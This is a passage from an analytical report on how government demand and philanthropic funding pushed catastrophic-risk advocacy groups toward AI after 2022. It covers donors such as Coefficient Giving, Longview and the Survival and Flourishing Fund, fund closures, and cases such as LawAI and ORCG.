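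Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, responded in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, an interview The Chronicle of Philanthropy published on 30 November 2023. He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He gave examples of work far removed from extinction risk, including a fellow who audited AI tools for equity and another who helped run the government's free Covid-19 test programme. He thought the government lacked independent expertise, and that without it companies would govern the technology themselves.

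The reply answers the charge that a donor gave fellows instructions, and Lazzaro's summary contains no evidence for that charge. The reply is weaker on the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy put almost $3 million into the 2022 class, and most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A senator with a free AI expert on staff will probably do more about AI than about nuclear war, whatever that expert believes. The effect may also last, since every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile for donors.

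The fellowship was still small compared with the technology industry's lobbying. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times as much.

### What governments wanted on other risks

Official interest in other hazards continued. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act less than a month after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the White House opened an office for pandemic preparedness and Britain published a biological security strategy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience described a "crucial window of opportunity" for both AI and biosecurity in a notice that Longterm Wiki preserved.

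In spring 2024 the Centre sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-running risks and gave oral evidence to a Lords inquiry on engineering biology. This helped officials who already had a process and wanted comments on it. On AI, by contrast, governments were setting up new bodies and had to find people to run them, and the prime minister was personally involved. No comparable summit or new institute drew staff to food security or national risk assessment. The growth of AI advice is evidence that AI took up a larger share of advocates' work, but not that it displaced other work, since neither the Centre's list nor GovAI's report records advocates turning down other requests to meet the demand for AI advice.

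### From safety to security

The British government's tone on AI changed when Keir Starmer replaced Sunak. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. When he addressed Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, ministers were struggling with budget cuts, and he presented AI as a solution, according to the New Statesman (2026). Ministers facing budget cuts want help using AI in public services, and some of the new outsiders came from organizations that could offer it. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* found that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty had all placed staff in the science and technology department.

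In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had described its original mission as minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers now emphasized cyberattacks and weapons, and said that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

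The British change was milder than it sounded for people worried about catastrophe, because security covers much of what they feared. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that he eventually spent about 80% of his advisory time across most of its research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. But the institute also looked elsewhere for leaders, choosing a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

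The summits moved further from Bletchley's focus on extreme risks, and experts on those risks were no longer obvious guests. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

In Washington, competition with China became the usual way to discuss AI. Fortune (2026) reported that executives and legislators at a March 2026 conference agreed that the AI race was an existential battle. Even so, an executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the framework as licensing in practice. Such a system needs experts to test the models, but it offers outside advocates less than the 2023 consultations did, because the administration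 was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

Voters also created demand for AI policy advice. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that politicians say they lead but typically follow voters, and move quickly when opinion shifts. In the midterm elections that November, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), they talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and much less about extinction. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) doubted that AI had decided many races but thought strong legislation was much more likely because campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda from January 2027, with hearings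 and subpoenas. Committees will need witnesses and draft bills, which AI policy groups can supply more easily than an organization that has kept most of its staff on other hazards.

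## How funders changed what they would pay for

Advocates rely mostly on donations, so they could meet ministers' new demand for AI advice only if donors paid for it. The FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become a major source of money for work on pandemics and AI, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. ChatGPT was released the same month, so either event could explain a change in advocates' work after 2022.

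### What the FTX collapse did

Within days of FTX's collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, by far the largest remaining donor, announced that the foundation would pause most new commitments to AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It would still honour existing promises and make some urgent grants. The foundation was also responding to a drop in its own capital that year, partly due to a fall in Meta's share price, and to the growing number of people seeking money.

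Staff then worked out which grants they could still afford. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* explains that they ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funds had made, by asking which of any two they would choose if they could make only one. They estimated how much the foundation could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and set a cutoff in the ranking. About 40% of the money in the foundation's own grants would have qualified outright, and another 30% only under certain conditions, such as needing little time to investigate.

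Karnofsky still expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. The higher bar therefore meant more competition for roughly the same money. He said he expected to end more grants than usual, because some existing grantees now fell below the bar, but would try to give them time to plan.

The new bar did not favour AI over pandemics. But when Open Philanthropy offered to consider projects that had lost FTX funding, in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by…*, it included only biosecurity, AI risk and building the longtermist community. People working on nuclear war or emergency food had no obvious place to apply. The loss of one donor could therefore narrow the field to another's priorities, without anyone deciding that AI mattered more than before.

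### FTX and ChatGPT as rival explanations

Alexander Berger, who became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in 2023, has given the fullest account of how the foundation interpreted these events. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes a review, begun at the end of 2022, of how to divide money between catastrophic risks and global health and well-being. The review considered three changes.

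One reason was that the foundation's assets fell by about half during 2022, then later recovered about half of the loss. This favoured grants on catastrophic risks. The foundation thought its health grants were mostly of similar value, close to the minimum it would accept, so a small rise in the minimum excluded many of them. Grants on catastrophic risks varied much more in value, and the best were far above the minimum.

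FTX's collapse supported the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and the fund's disappearance cut expected future funding for reducing catastrophic risks by more than half. Under the logarithmic rule from the earlier worked example, which Berger also used, the next dollar would do more than twice as much good. That is a reason to spend more on every hazard the Future Fund would have supported, but not to prefer AI to pandemics.

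Berger found the sudden prominence of AI harder to assess. It had drawn more attention to the risks, but few other philanthropists were funding work on them. New legislation, summits and safety institutes suggested that more was now achievable. He had also come to expect larger effects from AI, though some of his colleagues had expected such progress all along. The review ended with a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided that enough projects met the standard for funding.

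FTX's collapse and ChatGPT therefore explain different parts of the shift. The collapse explains why Open Philanthropy's priorities came to matter so much, and helps explain why the foundation put more weight on catastrophic risks as a group. It does not explain why the foundation favored AI among those risks, but ChatGPT and the policy debate that followed could. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks had also grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, and they barely increased in 2023, when the foundation was mainly hiring. The largest increases came from 2025 onwards, too late for a bankruptcy in 2022 to explain them well.

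In 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", reasoning that AI and engineered pandemics could kill many people in the near future. The new name sounds broader, but the foundation did not add a programme for nuclear war or food supply to go with it.

### Dependence on one donor

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default not to enter new ones. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks.

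Moskovitz, who also took part, said that when FTX arrived "it felt like plurality was happening", and that once it was gone he became fixated on the lack of other donors. He said each additional area took energy as well as money, because he had to think about it and answer for it. A proposal could therefore fail because it was awkward for the donor to defend, even if the foundation's staff thought it was a good use of money.

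Good Ventures also loosened its limits in October 2025, when its two founders became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, case by case. This gave advocates with conservative contacts in Washington a possible source of money.

Berger had been looking for donors other than Good Ventures. They supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million of the more than $1 billion in 2025. Those totals cover every cause, including a pooled fund against lead poisoning, so they do not show how much catastrophic-risk work still depended on Good Ventures.

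### How a donor steers without giving orders

Funders decide who can apply when they choose their focus areas, so they seldom have to tell advocates to work on AI. In early 2024, Open Philanthropy's programmes on catastrophic risk covered AI, biosecurity, forecasting, and recruiting and training people for the field. Applicants with other plans had to fit them into one of these areas.

The wording of a call for proposals narrows the choice further. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Even $200,000 would have funded the British parliamentary group described earlier for more than two years. But Coefficient Giving excluded governance work unlikely to matter much to catastrophic risks from AI. A plan to improve a country's whole risk register would probably not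 qualify, though one to improve its entry on AI might.

A restricted grant is one that an organization may spend only on a stated purpose. A small one may change little. Suppose an organization has £500,000 a year of unrestricted money and spends £200,000 of it on AI. A restricted AI grant of £200,000 can pay for that existing work and free the same amount for biosecurity. But if the grant is £600,000, AI work has to grow by at least £400,000. AI's share of the budget rises from 40% to about 55% or more, even if the director moves all the unrestricted money to other hazards. Those hazards could then get £500,000, up from £300,000, so AI's share would grow without any cut to other work.

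Matching offers let one donor influence where others give. If a foundation promises a pound for every pound an advocate raises for AI policy, a supporter with £10,000 to give can pay for £20,000 of AI policy work or £10,000 of anything else. This gives supporters with no strong view about which hazard matters most a reason to choose AI.

Renewals probably matter most to an organization that already has staff. When a two-year grant ends, it has to replace the money or dismiss the people it hired, and its director will notice which kinds of work funders renew. A donor's standards can also change after it makes a grant. Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford, when FTX's wealth made money seem plentiful. It later asked the owner to sell because the purchase would not have met its later, higher standard.

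By 2026 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was using grant renewals to encourage grantees to grow. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes asking strong grantees how they could spend more, including on computing power and higher salaries. The foundation's staff recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch AI figure was more than double what the foundation had given the group in the previous four years.

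In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger warned that this approach could lead a funder to believe it has all the answers and to treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He thought a foundation that funded any work that met its standard was more likely to learn from people who knew their subject better than it did. That would suit a general advocate better, since it could propose work that no programme officer had thought of.

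Grantmakers' limited time also puts small advocates at a disadvantage, regardless of anyone's view of AI. Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on its work. If a $100,000 grant takes nearly as long to investigate as a $10 million grant, a busy grantmaker will tend to choose the larger one, and few general advocates could spend $10 million.

### Where Coefficient Giving's money went

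The foundation's totals for AI and biosecurity since 2024 are the best available measure of the change at the largest donor.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected for the full year |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |
| Biosecurity's share of the two | 15% | 16% | Not comparable |

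The AI and biosecurity budgets both more than doubled in 2025. In these figures, AI did not displace biosecurity, which grew slightly faster. But AI's lead in dollars widened from $138 million to $286 million, so most new jobs were probably in AI.

The 2026 figures cover different periods. The AI figure is a forecast for the whole year, while the biosecurity figure counts only what the foundation had committed when it published the announcement. Biosecurity's share of the combined total is therefore misleadingly low, at 13%. At the pace of the first eight months, biosecurity grants would reach about $225 million for the year, or 18%. That estimate is also rough, because large grants arrive unevenly. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

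The figures also don't show what happened between 2022 and 2024, when many advocates began moving towards AI. They leave out nuclear war and all-hazards resilience, for which the announcement has no totals.

Coefficient Giving's leader, Berger, wrote in his March 2026 letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organizations takes more staff time per dollar than enlarging old ones. About six months later, it was on course to nearly triple. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving attributed the urgency partly to forecasts that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, would arrive sooner. It also expected other donors to arrive with much more money, and wanted organizations ready to use it.

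### How much of it was for AI policy

None of these totals measures spending on AI policy. They include fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people and starting organizations. Some of those people go into government, but much of the remaining money pays for laboratory research. According to Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If these grants are all part of the AI totals above, technical research accounted for about 60% of that year's increase, and a policy think tank could not have competed for most of that increase.

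The foundation continued to pay for policy work, although it had reasons to prefer technical research. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called the progress on policy in 2024 disappointing. The governor of California had vetoed an AI safety bill, the US Senate's inquiry had produced no meaningful legislation, and an organized lobby against safety rules had appeared. Technical research was becoming more fruitful as AI models improved. The foundation's governance team made its first open call for proposals in 2024, on six subjects.

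The 2026 announcement gives no figure for policy, though it mentions the hiring of Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington. It is also unclear which grants the foundation counts as policy. Berger's review discussed Epoch AI under governance and policy, but the 2026 announcement cites Epoch's renewal as an example of growth in the foundation's AI safety work. Outsiders cannot work out the total by adding up published grants because, as Berger explained, the foundation's database generally omits grants it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures.

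Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, ran a much smaller public fund for several risks, the Emerging Challenges Fund, whose policy grants are easier to count. Longview listed about $1.3 million in new grants from the fund for 2024. Six European groups received $733,000, or 57% of the total, for work on the European Union's AI Act. The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000 for work on non-nuclear deterrence, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $150,000 for advice on both AI and biosecurity.

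### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

An unofficial tally of the 2025 recommendations from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund assigned each of 89 organizations to one or two causes after a brief look at their websites. The low estimate for a cause counted only grants to organizations that clearly worked mainly on it. The high estimate added the full grants to others that did some work on it, and the best estimate was the midpoint.

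| Cause | Best estimate | Range | Share of $34.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2–30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3–2.9 million | 7.5% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | $0.03–0.29 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3–2.9 million | 6% |

The last row includes subjects as varied as longevity, forecasting and mathematics. Even the high estimate for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity is less than 1% of the money.

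The person who made the tally had the impression that the fund had once spread its grants more widely, with more for nuclear risk, all-hazards resilience and policy on other subjects. But earlier years had not been analyzed in the same detail, so the 86% cannot be compared with them to measure a trend.

By 2022 the fund had given the parliamentary group for future generations more than the best estimate for all "other catastrophic risks" in 2025, and it had given the Centre for Long-Term Resilience far more. But these sums built up over several rounds, and much of the Centre's grant would now fall in the AI and biosecurity rows, because it works on both. This rough comparison is consistent with the fund having narrowed its focus, but doesn't show by how much.

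The method also does not separate changes in funders' choices from changes in grantees' work. It classified organizations by their work over the previous two years, because many former grantees had moved mainly or entirely to AI. A fund that kept supporting the same groups would therefore appear to have shifted towards AI if those groups had.

Much of Tallinn's AI funding may suit advocates better than Coefficient Giving's. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for donors and grant applicants, lists certification of data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. Most of these would require legislation or regulators.

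### The funds that closed in 2026

Small donors who worried about several risks could give to a pooled fund, which collects many people's money and lets grantmakers choose the recipients. In 2026, two of the best-known of these funds announced that they were closing.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its leader, Caleb Parikh, explained that he and his colleagues were stepping back because other grantmakers had entered AI safety since 2017 and the managers had other projects they thought more valuable. He also doubted that reviewing applications full time gave people the deep knowledge needed to spot good ideas others had missed.

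Parikh's remaining reason was that some of the grants that excited him most, including grants to individuals and for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider. He called the Centre's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

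The managers chose to close the fund instead of handing it to a new team, because they thought its reputation depended on their own judgement. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million would help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor fund focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. EA Funds said that "for now" it would support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, because it saw fewer opportunities in those areas and had limited expertise in them. A plan to stockpile masks or reduce the number of warheads is therefore ineligible unless the applicant can connect it to AI. The two reasons may reinforce each other, since a fund without a biosecurity specialist will find fewer good biosecurity projects.

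The practical loss was smaller than the name change suggests. Parikh noted that the old fund had a broad longtermist remit on paper but had become mostly focused on AI risk over the previous few years, so the new name partly reflected what the grantmakers were already doing. The successor also remained a place for newcomers, with grants typically below $150,000 and applications always open.

Most of the old fund's remaining money will pass through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method. Evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Donors can therefore change which projects get money by choosing different evaluators, without judging applications themselves. The first round was expected to distribute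 $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. One commenter thought conflicts of interest would remain because the field is so small that evaluators would often be judging friends and former colleagues.

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund had a broader scope, covering AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It began in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors. In November 2025 Longview was still inviting contributions, and *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) reported that 2,171 donors had given $1.5 million that year, an average of about $700 each.

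Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* notice gives one reason for closing the fund: a public fund that covers several causes needs "sustained time and attention", while Longview's strength is advising major donors. This is plausible given the amounts involved. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview moved $60 million to AI safety in 2025, about 40 times what the public fund raised. Longview did not say that it now considered nuclear weapons or pathogens less important, and it kept a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy.

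Growth in AI funding contributed to both closures, though neither was presented as a choice of AI over other risks. It had brought many other grantmakers into Parikh's field and given his team more attractive work to do. It had also allowed Longview's advisers to direct more money in the time it took to run a small public fund.

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, made AI commitments in August 2026 worth about nine times what the two funds had ever granted. The funds' closure mattered more to people at the edges of the field. Small donors lost two ways to support work on extreme risks without choosing a hazard, and advocates with projects on several hazards lost two possible funders.

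### A fund with no one to give to

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a share of their income, relied on Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Its own Risks and Resilience Fund collects money from donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks and passes it to expert grantmakers. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, recommended Longview's fund after reviewing its reasoning and some private documents, and planned to give it half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's budget. The Long-Term Future Fund was the only other recipient.

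The two closures left Giving What We Can with no outside fund to recommend for these risks. It approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's nuclear weapons fund, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). The organisation aimed to finish that evaluation by December 2026. Even if the result was favourable, it did not expect to give that fund all of the money, because its donors differ on which risks matter most.

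Donations that arrived before October 2026 would go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. Much of the money from later donations would be held until Giving What We Can had evaluated more grantmakers in early 2027. If none was good enough, Giving What We Can was prepared to choose projects itself. Longview was directing its former donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, though it had not examined that fund in depth.

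### What is left, and who is arriving

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a pooled fund that still covers several hazards. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* has separate portfolios for AI, for biosecurity, and for nuclear risk and great-power conflict. A fourth, experimental portfolio can pay for resilience to several hazards at once and for ways to detect threats of any kind. Among these funds, this portfolio comes closest to what general advocates used to offer, although Founders Pledge describes it as a place for opportunities that don't fit elsewhere.

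Founders Pledge presents its small size and independence as advantages. It says that the largest funders can be too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular people, and it looks for the gaps they leave. One gap is unofficial diplomacy between rival powers. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year in total on such programmes involving the United States. AI has a special place here too, because all four portfolios are based on the idea that great powers must cooperate if the world is to manage transformative technology.

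AI safety itself has begun to depend less on one donor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these figures, many of which are best guesses.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
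| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The *Bulletin*'s 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own $351 million because the *Bulletin* counted the public grants of two of the foundation's funds and used different categories. When the smaller funders on the *Bulletin*'s list are included, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. Only the direction of this change is reasonably reliable, because some money appears twice and the 2026 amounts are forecasts.

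The new donors have reduced that dependence much more for AI than for other hazards. Much of the expected money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and EA Funds described other funders preparing to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. People who made their fortunes in AI may well want to spend them on reducing its dangers. Advocates who take their money to press for regulation of AI companies will have to show that the donors don't influence their advice.

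New programme names make it harder to track how funding is divided between hazards. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. A grant to detect new viruses could therefore appear in a table of AI funding, and an analyst who relied on the programme's name would mistake an increase in biosecurity funding for a decrease.

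Older foundations outside effective altruism have also begun to pay for this work. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an effort to give $100 million through 2031 for security in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It intends to support think tanks, universities and civil society groups. It had announced $10 million of exploratory grants in February and planned another $10 million by the end of the year. The $100 million averages about $20 million a year, which is small beside Coefficient Giving's budget but would be a large sum for policy organizations.

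Hewlett's priorities include rules for emerging technologies, safeguards for biotechnology and quantum computing, and the protection of power grids, water systems and hospitals. Its stated aim is to defend this infrastructure "against AI-enabled threats", so an applicant who wanted to protect a power grid would have to begin with what AI might do to it. Some of the work would also make the grid more resilient to other hazards, such as a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

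## How organizations converted: renaming, AI-only grants and new teams

A donor can change direction with its next grant, but an organization takes longer because it has staff with particular skills, unfinished projects and a name that people connect with its earlier work. Some leaders decided that AI mattered most and gave up their other subjects. Others wanted to keep a broad programme but found donors only for the AI part. Larger organizations could keep their existing teams and add AI work through a separate body or new hires. AI's share of the work rose in all these cases, but the consequences for work on other hazards were quite different.

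### A change of mind at the Legal Priorities Project

The Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and dropped its work on everything except AI. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea for the project to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in about 2018. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez founded it in late 2019 to find out which areas of law most deserved research, so it wasn't committed to any one hazard at first. It was more a research group than an advocacy group, but it also analysed policy proposals, including the British bill on the well-being of future generations that the parliamentary group had helped to redesign.

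In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project was still working on a wide range of subjects, according to the annual report it posted on 2 May 2023. Its researchers wrote about legal protection for future generations, extreme climate change and the duties of states under international law. A writing competition with prizes of up to $30,000 covered how regulators' cost-benefit analysis could account for catastrophes. Laurens Prins, who joined in 2022, interviewed biosecurity experts and drew up ten goals that legal measures might serve, then surveyed experts on which they would put first.

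In the same report, the group announced its turn to AI and gave five reasons. Transformative AI seemed likely to arrive sooner than the staff had expected. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had made legal scholars and policymakers take AI seriously. Researchers were also starting to agree on useful measures to which lawyers could contribute, such as safety evaluations and rules on computing power. The other two reasons concerned the group's earlier work. Academics and officials had become less receptive to anything explicitly longtermist since the collapse of FTX, and the group thought it had already argued for protecting future generations so successfully that more papers would add little. Both of those points were also consistent with choosing biosecurity over AI, so the case for AI in particular depended on the first three.

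The group planned to finish Prins's report on biological risks but start no major new research on protecting future generations in general. New work would focus on AI and American law, because an American company was most likely to build the most powerful systems. Staff would also write more short reports, which reach decision-makers faster than journal articles. The EA Forum page lists a post from 28 November 2023 that links to the old website and one from 7 February 2024 under the name LawAI, so the group probably changed its name seven to nine months after the announcement.

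LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* gives a shorter account. After exploring subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the founders became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, saw little rigorous legal research on it, and decided to "focus exclusively on AI". This account omits FTX and the diminishing returns on earlier work, so the decision looks more like a pure judgment about AI than it did in 2023.

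The group's stated mission also changed. In its 2022 tax filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *Legal Priorities Inc*, it said that trying to tackle the world's most pressing problems had led it to focus on protecting future generations. Its current mission statement, in Charity Navigator's *Legal Priorities Inc*, mentions only the legal challenges of AI. The charity is still registered as Legal Priorities Inc.

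The table combines tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* with staff numbers from the group's own reports. The 2025 spending figure comes from LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.46 million | $1.14 million | 6.1 full-time equivalents |
| 2023 | $0.96 million | $1.12 million | 6.7 full-time equivalents in January |
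| 2024 | $7.85 million | $2.06 million | 20 people at the end of the year |
| 2025 | Not given | $5.1 million | 28 people at the end of the year |

LawAI's staff figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier ones count part-time work and closely involved contractors. Its 2022 tax filing lists five employees. But the difference in counting is much too small to explain the growth, and LawAI expected to grow its staff by another 50% in 2026.

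Most of LawAI's money arrived after it had decided to focus on AI. Its revenue fell by a third in 2023, the year it announced the change. It ended that year with net assets of about $226,000, enough for roughly ten weeks of spending. Revenue then rose eightfold in 2024, under the new name. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* lists $5.0 million from the National Philanthropic Trust across 2023 and 2024. Most of that must have come in 2024, since total contributions the year before were less than $0.9 million. The trust manages giving accounts for other donors, so the filings do not identify who chose to fund LawAI.

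This order of events supports the group's account that it changed its mind and was not following a grant it already had. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* also records a $170,000 Open Philanthropy grant for general support in June 2023, with a description that mentions both AI and biosecurity, so at least one important donor was willing to fund the group without requiring it to drop biosecurity. But an organization with ten weeks of money in reserve has to think about what donors will want next. The Legal Priorities Project said in its 2022 report that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers and that some of them had cut back. Its leaders could sincerely believe that AI came first and also know that this belief would help them raise money.

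The change was displacement in the sense used here, even though the organization's spending more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Work on pandemics and future generations went from a substantial part of the programme to nothing, because the staff who might have done it worked on AI. Prins, who led the biosecurity work, is not on the staff list in the 2025 report. The absolute loss was small, since the group had only 3.6 full-time equivalents in research in 2022, but few lawyers worked on these subjects to begin with.

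The conversion also moved the group further into policy work. In early 2023 it preferred to supply research to people already close to policymakers, because it had little policy experience and feared polarizing the debate. By 2025 LawAI was drafting model legislation and briefing congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Applications for the group's seasonal research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. Governments and young lawyers wanted far more help with AI law than they ever had with the rights of future generations.

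### AI-only money at the Observatorio

The Spanish-language group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales renamed itself Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, say the organization began in February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX. Unlike LawAI, it kept a name that covers every hazard, and it wanted to keep its programme equally broad. By 2024 it had four workstreams: AI, pandemic preparedness, food supply after a sudden loss of sunlight, and national systems for managing risk.

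Its donors were more selective. Open Philanthropy recommended $110,000 for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the European Union and Latin America. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* records another $212,510 in October 2024, spread over two years, for AI Risk Explorer, a website about how AI might cause harm. According to ORCG's review of 2024, Longview Philanthropy also funded its work on the European Union's AI Act, including the code of practice. The AI workstream had funding through 2025, but the other three were short of money.

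In November 2024, ORCG warned in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas, 2024) that without donations, most of its projects planned for 2025 in the three other areas would very probably not go ahead. In a second appeal, probably posted on 30 April 2025, it said it risked ending all its projects outside AI and needed at least $55,000 within a month to decide whether to continue them. The table adds up the cost ranges in the two appeals.

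| Workstream | November 2024 request | Spring 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biosecurity | $85,000–140,000 | $38,000–78,000 |
| Food supply | $95,000–145,000 | $50,000–85,000 |
| Risk management | $100,000–150,000 | $60,000–250,000 |
| Total | $280,000–435,000 | $148,000–413,000 |

The programme's minimum cost fell by almost half between the appeals. In November the plans included an exercise with Argentine officials on a loss of sunlight, a study of how Mexican hospitals had coped with Covid-19, and a handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging risks. By spring the programme had three projects: helping Spain and three Latin American countries apply the OECD framework, campaigning to include nuclear winter in Brazil's national risk plan, and holding a biosecurity workshop in Mexico.

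Even so, $55,000 would have covered only the cheapest version of either the Brazilian campaign or the Mexican workshop, and not the work on the OECD framework. ORCG presented the sum as a way to find out whether donors wanted this work at all. The two Open Philanthropy grants for AI totaled nearly six times as much.

ORCG also changed its argument. In November it had defended a balanced portfolio and warned that the boom in AI safety funding could overshadow equally important areas. In the spring it said its other work mattered particularly because AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, speed up the design of biological weapons and help people attack infrastructure. It now described its biosecurity and food projects partly as work on AI-related risks. This change was reasonable and probably improved the group's chances with donors who cared most about AI.

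ORCG had so little general funding that the AI grants could not free much of it for other subjects. The grants kept the organization going but could not pay for a Brazilian food campaign.

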